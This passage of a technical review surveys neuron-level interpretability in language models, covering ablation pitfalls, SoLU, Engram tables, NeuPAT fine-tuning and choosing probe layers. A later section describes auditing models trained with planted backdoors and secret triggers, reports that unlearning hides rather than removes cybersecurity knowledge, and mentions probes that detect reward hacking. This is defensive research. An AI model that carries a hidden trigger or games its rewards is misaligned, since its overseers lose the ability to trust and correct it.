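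A neuron that reappears when training starts from different random weights is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Excess correlation strengthens this test by comparing each match with the best match among random mixtures of neurons.

But finding a similar neuron in another model doesn't show that the model relies on the neuron or that its label is right. Failing to find one doesn't show that the label is wrong, either. An experiment by Oh and colleagues with shuffled output vectors suggests that two models can do the same job without having closely matching neurons.

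### Information that the model doesn't use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the neurons that probes rank highly. They ranked neurons, here the dimensions of word vectors in a multilingual version of BERT, by how informative each was about properties such as tense and gender. Two of their rankings came from probes, and the third came from comparing each neuron's average values, for example on singular and plural words.

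In one study, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it ranked dimensions by usefulness. In some cases, one type of probe was more accurate with the dimensions ranked least useful than another type was with the dimensions it ranked highest. The first type was better at memorising which label went with which word.

To see which dimensions the model used, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked ones towards their average values for the opposite category. A shift succeeds if it changes only the property, for example by turning "makes" into "made". For grammatical number in Spanish in the last layer, the simple ranking reached a 40% success rate with 80 dimensions. The ranking from the usually more accurate probe reached only 16%, with 140 dimensions.

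Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between explanations and causal effects. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, so the explanations had missed more influential neurons for these concepts.

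Newer work selects neurons by their outputs as well as by what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen this way steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This is good evidence that the neurons' output vectors have the expected effect, but not good evidence of what the neurons do on ordinary text.

### When ablation misleads

Ablation can miss neurons that share a job. Suppose three neurons each add 4 to the logit of the right answer, and the only other possible answer has a logit of 0:

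| Neurons removed | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 99.999% |
| One | 99.97% |
| Two | 98.2% |
| All three | 50% |

Removing any one neuron seems to do nothing, as with most of the "an" neurons. Measuring the logit instead of the probability would reveal each neuron's contribution there, but this doesn't always work, because later parts of a model can also compensate for what is missing. Researchers call this the hydra effect. Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's second layer without increasing its error rate, but those dimensions may still contribute when they are intact.

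Zeroing can also exaggerate a neuron's importance, because it puts the model in an unnatural state. When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 600 to 700 dimensions, BERT often predicted nonsensical punctuation, which tells us little about tense or gender. Shifting the values was far more informative. For gender in Spanish, shifting 50 dimensions in the second layer caused errors on 49% of words, most of them the intended change of gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions caused errors on only 1% of words, none of them the intended change.

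A good ablation replaces activations with values from other real inputs, and ablates neurons together if they are likely to substitute for one another. It also needs a control that changes the same number of other neurons in the same layers by a similar amount. Without this control, a large effect might only show that the model is sensitive to large changes.

### Types or cut-offs on a continuum

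A label can pass all these tests without marking a distinct type of neuron. Researchers often measure a property that varies continuously and label every neuron above a cut-off. They can check whether the labelled neurons are a separate type by plotting the property for all neurons and looking for clusters with few neurons in between.

In one invented model, the neurons' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. In another, 95% of neurons have scores close to 0 and 5% have scores close to 0.9.

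| Cut-off | Neurons labelled if scores form a continuum | Neurons labelled if scores form two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 5% |

When neurons vary continuously instead of forming two separate clusters, the number that get a label depends on the exact cut-off. Lowering the cut-off for universal neurons from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubled their number in GPT-2 Small, which suggests that universality is a matter of degree. Massive activations look much more like a distinct type, since they can be thousands of times larger than typical values.

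Gerstner and Schütze's input–output classes only partly match the clusters in their data, because the cut-offs on the cosines don't always fall between clusters. A rule that selects a fixed percentage of neurons is even weaker evidence of distinct types. For example, the usual entropy method for finding language neurons starts from the lowest-scoring 1%, so it would produce candidates even if no separate group existed.

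Cammarata's 90% estimate also depends on where raters set their thresholds, so it is better read as a description of how specific neurons tend to be than as a count of neurons that belong to a natural type.

Neurons can fall into two real types even when their scores on one measurement show no gap, because the types can overlap. For example, two equally common groups with bell-shaped scores and the same spread form a single hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Researchers could look for clusters using several properties together, and check whether those clusters also appear on new text and in other training runs. If the clusters don't reappear, reporting each neuron's score is more accurate than assigning it a type.

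### What a well-supported label reports

- The model, layer and neuron, and the sign of the activations that the label describes.
- Whether the label concerns what activates the neuron, what it writes, or its role in a task.
- Precision and recall on new text from several sources, including near misses such as "Thursday" for a neuron that fires on "Wednesday".
- The score that the same procedure gives to a suitable baseline, and how many neurons the researchers searched.
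- The effect of changing the neuron, alone and together with likely substitutes, compared with a matched control.
- Any cut-off, and how many neurons would get the label if it were slightly higher or lower.

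## Neuron types in architecture design and training

If neuron labels describe something real, they might help people build and train models as well as inspect them. A label could prompt a design, or researchers could use it afterwards to explain a design they chose for other reasons. Researchers proposed gated attention as a remedy for outliers, so a label did prompt that design, though it was a label for activations rather than neurons.

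### An activation function for single-concept neurons

The most direct attempt to design a model around a type of neuron is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted more monosemantic neurons, so they replaced GELU with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's nonlinearity, one for each neuron, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. GELU treats each neuron separately, but the softmax makes the neurons in a layer compete. This is what happens in a layer with four neurons:

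| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A strong signal in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore tend to give each important concept its own neuron.

Models that used SoLU alone performed like standard models that were 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. With layer normalisation added after SoLU, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as standard models of the same size, and training was less than 1% slower.

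To see whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, some of the researchers read about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model:

| Size of model | Interpretable neurons with GELU | Interpretable neurons with SoLU |
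|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain for models with up to 40 layers is fairly convincing because it was similar at each size. In the 64-layer model, the difference of about 25 neurons against 20 could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

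They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models, so some of the gain may have come from the normalisation.

### What the extra normalisation let back in

Layer normalisation ignores the overall size of a vector. If SoLU shrinks every activation to a quarter of its size, the normalisation makes them four times larger again. In fact, the softmax's denominator cancels out completely:

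LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x))

A concept spread over many neurons can therefore still pass through the layer, provided that no neuron is strongly active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues later suspected that this was partly why performance recovered. They had been examining activations before the normalisation, where such a concept appears only weakly and is easy to miss.

One researcher checked this for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among about a thousand examples, weak activations occurred on unrelated text much more often after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal, covered a single neuron, and was done by someone who knew which examples were which, but it suggests that SoLU made some concepts easier to find while hiding others.

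Elhage and colleagues treated the recovery in performance as moderate evidence for superposition, since the model did better once it could spread concepts over several neurons again. But the normalisation may also have helped by making training easier, which was their original reason for adding it.

They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. In a note added to the paper, they say that clean strong activations are probably a poor guide for designing a monosemantic model, because a neuron can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to many others. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, so competition between neurons isn't enough to prevent them.

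SoLU was clearly designed in response to a type of neuron, but it did not clearly achieve its goal. It did help the researchers explore early-layer neurons. They had made almost no progress on these in ordinary models, but soon understood many of them in SoLU models. One neuron fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three others each fire on the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), and none of them fires on the English word.

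### A lookup table for short phrases

Many early-layer neurons recognise words or short sequences of tokens, like the detectors that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT. A lookup table can do this with much less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek built one into its Engram models, which *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced. At each position in the text, an Engram module works as follows:

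1. It converts variants of a token, such as "Weather" and "weather", to a single form.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. For each sequence, eight hash functions calculate which rows to read from tables of learned vectors.
3. It joins the 16 retrieved vectors into one memory vector.
4. It compares the memory vector with the residual stream to calculate a gate value.
5. It multiplies the information from the memory vector by the gate value and adds the result to the stream. (The original version also passes this result through a short convolution, which mixes in information from earlier positions.)

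The tables can't have a row for every sequence, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 quadrillion sequences of three tokens. Different sequences sometimes share a row, but two that share a row under one hash function will rarely share one under all eight. The gate also limits the effect of shared rows, because it can shrink a retrieved vector that doesn't fit the context. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gates open for fixed phrases and for names that span several tokens.

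This design can add many parameters with little extra computation, since the model reads only a few table rows for each token. Engram-40B has 18.5 billion parameters in its tables but uses the same amount of computation as Engram-27B. DeepSeek trained both on 262 billion tokens, with Engram modules in layers 2 and 15.

DeepSeek's analysis concludes that the tables spare early layers from reconstructing fixed patterns, which leaves more of the network's depth for reasoning. This fits what researchers have found about early-layer neurons, since a model that can look up "Trending" doesn't need a neuron to recognise it.

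The neuron types seem to help explain the design, but they may not be the reason it was developed. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes the motive as reducing the large amount of computation that existing mixture-of-experts models waste on simple vocabulary matching. Tables of short word sequences are also much older than transformers, so designers could have thought of using them without studying neuron types.

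A neuron census could show whether DeepSeek's conclusion about layers also holds for neurons. If the tables replace phrase detectors, an Engram model should have fewer of these neurons in its early layers than a model of the same size trained on the same text without the tables. Any layers before the first module would be a useful comparison, because they can't use what it retrieves.

By October 2026, Engram layers had spread beyond the original experiments to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek's version drops the convolution, while Qwen's keeps it.

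### Models with very few connections

A neuron with a clear label can still be hard to study if it has thousands of connections. A gated neuron in OLMo-7B, for example, has two input vectors with 4,096 weights each. In 2025, OpenAI researchers addressed this problem by training small transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

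The researchers then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task. The remaining circuits were small, and many of their neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts. But making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the roughly 8 billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B.

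The aim here was to simplify the connections rather than to produce a particular type of neuron. Unlike SoLU with its extra normalisation, this approach clearly reduces capability, so companies are unlikely to use it for their main models. It may be more useful for studying small examples of mechanisms that larger models also contain.

### A vision model that became easier to read by accident

Architectural changes can also make neurons easier to interpret without being designed to. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret.

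Cammarata argues that flaws in the original architecture overloaded the later layers, and that weak interpretability tools made these layers look even worse. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, so the improvements, rather than retraining alone, seem to have made the difference.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest remained broadly legible, even though they should have been the hardest to read if networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. Their neurons covered coarser concepts. For example, a small model might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises a similar result, in which neurons also seemed to stay interpretable when Cammarata forced layers to use very few of them.

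Elhage and colleagues had noticed the same kind of splitting in language models. For instance, a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small SoLU model seemed to become several neurons for individual hexadecimal characters in a larger one.

The vision result may not tell us much about language models. The last layer of an image classifier comes just before a choice between named categories, such as breeds of dog, so training rewards neurons that match those categories. The middle layers of a language model have no such categories to match. Anyone rating neurons in a small model also has to decide whether a neuron that responds to many things represents one broad concept or several unrelated ones.

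In this case, the label did not influence the choice of architecture. Something similar may have happened with language models. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in an ordinary Qwen model have one dominant causal role, although its designers had not tried to make it interpretable.

The difference between the 35% for GELU models in 2022 and Cammarata's 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B doesn't show that newer architectures have solved the problem, because the tools, standards and units of counting have also changed. Researchers could isolate the effect of architecture by training GELU, SoLU and SwiGLU models on the same text and having raters judge them with the same tools, without knowing which model was which. They would also need to compare neurons on the same tokens, because inneratom-ai found that expert routing can make neurons look more selective than they are.

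### Training some neurons and freezing others

Labels can also guide fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a finished model on new data. Fine-tuning often damages abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. If developers know which neurons support those abilities, they can try to protect those neurons.

The simplest way to do this is to multiply each weight's update by a mask:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

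The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight. A mask applied to the gradient determines which weights train, with 1 letting a weight train normally and 0 keeping it frozen. Freezing a gated neuron requires a mask of 0 for every weight in its two input vectors and its output vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights.

A neuron's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen. Its input comes from earlier layers, so if those change, the neuron may start firing on different text. Later layers may also start using its output differently.

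### NeuPAT's four roles

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, used this approach to teach language models to understand images. Such training tends to make a model worse at text-only tasks. NeuPAT first runs the language model on small samples of text and images and gives each neuron a score for each:

score = |w_out| × √(mean of the squared activations)

The score is high if a neuron has a long output vector and strong activations. It measures how much the neuron typically adds to the residual stream, but not whether the addition helps.

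NeuPAT then ranks the neurons in each layer by their text score and selects from the top until the selected neurons account for 80% of the layer's total. It does the same with the image scores. Each neuron's role depends on which of the two lists it is on. Take an invented layer with four neurons, where each set of scores adds up to 100:

| Neuron | Text score | Image score | On which list | Role | Treatment in training |
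|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | Both | Shared | Trained, with a penalty for changing |
| B | 30 | 12 | Text | Language | Frozen |
| C | 12 | 35 | Image | Multimodal | Trained normally |
| D | 8 | 8 | Neither | Reserve | Trained normally |

In the real model, about 45% of neurons are shared, 20% are language neurons, 20% are multimodal and 15% are reserve neurons. A neuron's role is defined relative to the rest of its layer. For example, Neuron B also responds to images, but not strongly enough to be included in the image list.

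For each shared neuron, training adds this penalty to the loss:

0.1 × |change in input weights|² + 0.1 × (1 − cos(new w_out, old w_out))

The first part penalizes changes in what makes the neuron fire, and the second penalizes changes in the direction of its output vector but not in its length. Doubling the length adds no penalty, while turning the vector by 60° adds a penalty of 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05.

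### How well NeuPAT works

Jin and colleagues connected an image encoder to Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained the combined model on about 780,000 examples of instructions involving images. They compared NeuPAT with training the whole language model and with several other ways of limiting the damage:

| Method | Average on 11 language tests | Average on 5 image tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 48.99 | Not applicable |
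| Train the whole model | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| LoRA | 45.82 | 58.07 |
| EWC | 46.27 | 57.51 |
| WINGS | 46.22 | 62.17 |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |

(LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. WINGS changes the architecture.)

NeuPAT did best on language and came second to WINGS on images. Its language average is slightly above the original model's because it beats that model on some tests, including by six points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But it still scores lower on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, where the original model scored 64.6, NeuPAT 56.4 and the fully trained model 50.4.

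The paper's abstract reports that NeuPAT recovers 94.5% of the lost language ability, but the averages above imply slightly more than 100%. A stricter calculation would give no credit for beating the original model. Full training loses 55.7 points in total across the 11 tests, while NeuPAT scores below the original on three of them, by a total of 11.0 points. By this measure, NeuPAT recovers about 80% of the loss, which is still a good result.

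NeuPAT also did better on language than full training in five other models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On a smaller set of tests, its advantage ranged from 3.9 to 8.8 points. Image scores were almost the same in four models and higher in Llama-3.1-8B, mainly because of one test.

### Would other neurons have worked as well?

These comparisons don't show that the roles matter. NeuPAT freezes a fifth of the neurons and holds back nearly half, so it might protect language simply by changing the model less. To check this, Jin and colleagues kept the number of neurons in each role the same but assigned the roles at random. They also tried treating every neuron alike. These averages use three language tests and three image tests, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

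| Treatment | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Train all neurons | 49.58 | 72.12 |
| Freeze all neurons | 55.60 | 69.55 |
| Penalise changes to all neurons | 53.27 | 70.79 |
| NeuPAT with random roles | 50.34 | 70.60 |
| NeuPAT with the same proportions in every layer | 53.78 | 72.23 |
| NeuPAT | 54.41 | 72.73 |

Assigning roles to neurons at random preserved language ability only slightly better than training everything did, and it lowered the image score. This is the best evidence that NeuPAT's way of choosing neurons matters. Varying the proportions between layers helps much less, since fixed proportions scored within a point of the full method on both averages.

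NeuPAT's advantage over random roles is uneven, however. More than 70% of the gap on language comes from bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles on which even the original model scored only 13.2. NeuPAT scored 10.7 and random roles scored 1.9. NeuPAT's advantage was 2.3 points on maths word problems and 1.2 points on programming, and the table gives no error ranges.

Experiments that changed the treatment of one role at a time give some support for the labels. Training the language neurons instead of freezing them lowered the language average by 2.9 points. Freezing the reserve neurons didn't change the language average but lowered the image average by 1.3 points. Freezing the shared neurons raised the language average to 55.81 but lowered the image average to 70.75, so protecting neurons that both kinds of input use heavily seems to involve a trade-off.

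Safety training has the same difficulty with neurons that matter for both safety and helpfulness. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) argues that this overlap causes the alignment tax, the loss of helpfulness that can follow safety training. Freezing the shared neurons might preserve one ability, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn the other.

NeuPAT's neuron labels prompted its training method, but they mean less than their names suggest. A "language neuron" is one that scores high on text and lower on images, so it might respond to programming code or punctuation. Jin and colleagues describe the roles as approximations based on how neurons respond, not as causal explanations.

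### Language neurons and cross-lingual transfer

Neurons that respond to particular languages have been less useful for training. Models often perform worse in languages with little training data. In 2025, Mondal, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned only the neurons for such languages in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, hoping that abilities learned in English would carry over. They selected the neurons using LAPE and another rule based on how often neurons fire. The fine-tuning did little to improve the models' reading comprehension or their ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

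This makes sense if language neurons mostly convert words into a shared form and back, while reasoning depends on neurons that all languages share, as Wang and colleagues' ablations suggest. Training the language neurons may improve how a model writes Vietnamese but not how it reasons about a Vietnamese text.

The result also shows that a causal test isn't enough to justify training a group of neurons, because the neurons that control a behaviour may not be the ones that limit the model's performance. For example, raising the activations of Indonesian neurons can make Llama 2 answer in Indonesian, but the answers don't become more accurate.

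Even a successful result would need controls. Training a small part of a model often works reasonably well whichever part it is, because the remaining weights keep most of the model's abilities intact and the trained ones can adapt. A method that trains 1% of neurons should therefore do better than:

- training the same number of random neurons in the same layers
- training neurons with similarly strong activations but a different label
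- LoRA with the same number of trained weights
- training the whole model with a lower learning rate.

Without the first two, we can't tell whether the label helped. Without the others, we can't tell whether choosing neurons was worth the trouble.

### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Labels may be more useful for studying what training has already done. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired during pretraining.

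They studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a known problem:

- A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger.
- Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly more generally.
- Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though the outputs have no apparent connection to the trait.

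Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and developed ways to identify the behaviour from the weights. In their tests, neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model to recommend one brand of car whenever a user mentions a holiday. If the training reused the neurons' existing functions, an auditor could sort the neurons by how much they had changed and read their labels from the base model. Neurons for holidays, cars and recommendations near the top of the list would suggest what to test, even if the auditor had never thought of combining those topics. The auditor would have to label the changed neurons from scratch if the training had instead created entirely new functions.

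There is similar evidence for directions in the residual stream. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop and reconsider an earlier step. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* identified a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that is linked to this behavior. Adding the direction to the residual stream of a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B makes that model backtrack. Reasoning training seems to have put an existing direction to a new use.

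An auditor needs access to the base model for these comparisons. Large changes aren't always suspicious, because harmless fine-tuning changes neurons too. A good control would be a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned for the same length of time on ordinary data. Test models with one planted behaviour may be unusually easy to audit. If a problem developed gradually during months of varied training, the changes might be much more spread out.

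### Where "unlearned" knowledge goes

Shone and Dunlap also applied this comparison to unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They tested public models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports results on WMDP-cyber, a test with 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When asked to choose A, B, C or D, some of the models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

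Studying the neurons helped show how the knowledge stays hidden. Four of the methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seem to leave most of the computation intact. The answer develops in the middle of the network, and the model suppresses it near the end. Neurons that were already active on all text become 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with TAR. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers rank first again.

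Other methods behave more like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text triggering a disruption of the model's internal calculations. These methods looked the most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test. In models trained with K-FADE or CUT, the researchers removed the one direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's internal signals. This raised the share of questions on which the correct answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

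Here researchers used the label "always-on neuron" to explain a training method after the fact. Gradient ascent wasn't designed to amplify such neurons, but amplifying them is apparently an easy way for training to lower the score. Restoring a few dozen neurons is also more informative than further training, which could teach the model the answers again. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had addressed this worry differently, by retraining unlearned models on some of the missing facts and testing them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

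## Choosing which layers to probe

A probe usually reads the residual stream at one layer, so researchers have to choose which layer to use. A common approach, called a sweep, is to train a probe on every layer and keep the best one. But if particular types of neurons appear at particular depths, researchers might be able to pick a layer, or at least narrow the range, before training any probes.

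The choice of layer matters more now that probes are becoming safety tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended) in real time.

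### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that language models process text in four stages. They first disrupted four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by either deleting a single layer, so the residual stream passed that point unchanged, or swapping two neighbouring layers. They then measured how much each change altered the model's predictions.

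Suppose the stream is x, and two neighbouring layers add f and g to it:

- normal order: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))
- swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))
- first layer deleted: x + g(x)

If each layer's addition is small compared with x, both layers still receive almost their usual input after a swap, so the sum barely changes. Deleting a layer always removes its contribution. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

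The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy when layers were deleted or swapped. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. GPT-2 was generally more robust, possibly because it was trained with dropout and has fewer parameters per layer.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose the four stages:

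| Stage | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Attention favours the previous five tokens, and the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds more abstract properties of the text | Probes improve quickly, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those properties into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear, and MLPs contribute more relative to attention |
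| Residual sharpening | Removes what the final prediction doesn't need | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs are largest |

The layer deletions and swaps support only part of this table. They show that the first layer is special and, in Pythia, the last one too. They can't separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling because the models tolerate changes to layers in both stages, so that boundary depends on the other measurements.

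### The depth of prediction and suppression neurons

To locate the later stages, Lad and colleagues classified neurons by the kurtosis and skew of their token scores, as in the earlier work on universal neurons. They covered 11 models, adding three from Microsoft's Phi family. Prediction neurons again appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through, or about layer 27 in a 32-layer model. Suppression neurons are again densest at the end.

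As prediction neurons become more common, the logit lens's prediction approaches the model's final prediction much faster. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, and its predictions also converge more slowly. This suggests that prediction neurons cause the convergence, but the two measurements aren't independent. Both use the unembedding matrix, so both will miss information that earlier layers store in other directions.

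"Residual sharpening" is also a slightly misleading name, because in some Pythia models the entropy of the logit lens's prediction rises in the last layers, meaning the prediction becomes less certain. Suppression neurons can make a prediction sharper by removing weak candidates, or flatter by lowering the probability of the top one.

The proportions of neuron types vary a lot between models. In the Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2. All 11 models have plain neurons. Skew alone doesn't distinguish prediction neurons from suppression neurons in gated models, so the 85% figure may not apply to Llama or Qwen.

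Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averaging their results may hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

### How GPT-2 joins the pieces of a word

The first stage is the easiest to connect to a specific mechanism. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". To represent the whole word at "iens", the model has to move information there from "sap", so some attention head must attend from "iens" to "sap".

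Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for such heads without running the model on any text. In GPT-2, the stream at position *i* starts as the sum of a token vector e_i and a position vector p_i. The score that decides how much position *i* attends to an earlier position *j* therefore splits into six terms. The most relevant one depends on the two tokens:

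token affinity = e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

Here W combines the head's query and key weights, and σ is the size by which normalisation divides each vector. Two more terms depend only on position, two mix tokens with positions, and the last depends only on the earlier token.

Out of 50,257 possible tokens, head 7 in the first layer gives its highest affinity for "iens" to "sap", followed by "Al" (as in "Aliens"). For "Jackson", the same head gives high affinity to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

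Kamoda and colleagues checked this more systematically by measuring how well each head's affinities pick out the tokens that most often come just before a given token in web text. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all tokens, head 7 scored 0.88, while head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly matches a token with itself.

The position terms also favour nearby tokens. On real text, head 7 attended to recent tokens much as expected from these terms. Head 1 didn't, because its preference for identical tokens was stronger. Head 7 also tends to give rare tokens more attention, whatever the current token is.

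This is good evidence that the first attention layer of GPT-2 can join word pieces. But many words are a single token, and Kamoda and colleagues don't explain how the model avoids joining these to their neighbours. Their full decomposition also doesn't carry over to models such as Llama 3, which have no bias terms in these layers and encode position differently.

### What the stages imply for probes

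If the four stages are right, the best layer for a probe should depend on what it is meant to detect:

| Target of the probe | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | Is this token "iens"? | The start of the network |
| A word made of several tokens | Is this word "sapiens"? | Just after the earliest layers, at the word's last token |
| An abstract property | Is this statement true? | After the early layers and before the midpoint |
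| The coming token | Will the next token be "ing"? | The second half, especially near the peak in prediction neurons |

The token position matters as well as the layer. No layer can represent "sapiens" with certainty at the token "sap", because the model has no access to later tokens at that position.

These predictions concern where information first becomes easy to read, which may not be where a probe works best. An abstract property could remain readable long after the feature-engineering stage, unless a later layer cancels it. If many early neurons remove information about the current token, as Voita and colleagues argued from the weights of OPT, word identity is more likely to fade.

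The prediction for abstract properties is also partly circular, because Lad and colleagues used improving probe accuracy as one of the signs of the feature engineering stage, citing earlier work on probes for places and dates. Better probe accuracy in these layers would confirm that observation but would not be a new test of the theory.

Some accounts of stages don't help with choosing a layer. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025), a study of hallucinations, describes an "understanding" stage that uses attention and a "query" stage that uses the MLP, but every layer of a standard transformer contains both.

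### Do probes follow the stages?

The way models process maths word problems fits the general shift across layers from surface wording to abstract content. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examined the residual stream at every layer, just before the model gives its final answer, on 1,200 problems that the model solves correctly. The problems came from 75 templates, and those from the same template differ in details such as the numbers.

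In the study, the cosine similarity between these vectors dropped suddenly at layers 22, 36, 40 and 80. Separately trained probes also pointed to layers 22, 40 and 80. By layer 22, the stream at this position has replaced the surface words with an abstract description of the operations. Specific content such as the numbers appears only at layer 40. The agreement between the two methods is useful because a few very large dimensions can distort cosine similarity.

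The numbers were available from the first layer at the positions where they appear in the problem. A probe for them might therefore need layer 40 at the end of the prompt but work in the first layer at the number tokens. A recommendation such as "use the middle layers" is incomplete unless it also specifies the token position.

The evidence for truthfulness is less direct. Lad and colleagues cite experiments on truth and sentiment in which changing the activations had the largest effect in the feature-engineering layers. But the best layer for changing a model's behaviour needn't be the best layer to probe, because a late layer may still contain the information even if little computation remains for a change to affect.

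Different typologies can also suggest different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups for retrieval and computation are most common in layers 17 to 22, just past the midpoint, and the 28 addition neurons are in layer 18. Someone who followed the four stages and probed for a sum before the midpoint would probably look too early. If conditional enrichment neurons really help recall facts, their depth suggests even earlier layers.

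Lad and colleagues came closest to testing neuron types directly. They trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", using 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model. Probes that used groups of prediction neurons exceeded the model's average accuracy.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the probe only had to answer yes or no on a balanced dataset, while the model had to predict a token from its whole vocabulary. The experiment shows that groups of these neurons carry more information than any one of them, but it didn't compare selecting neurons by type with sweeping the layers, so it doesn't show that selecting by type works better.

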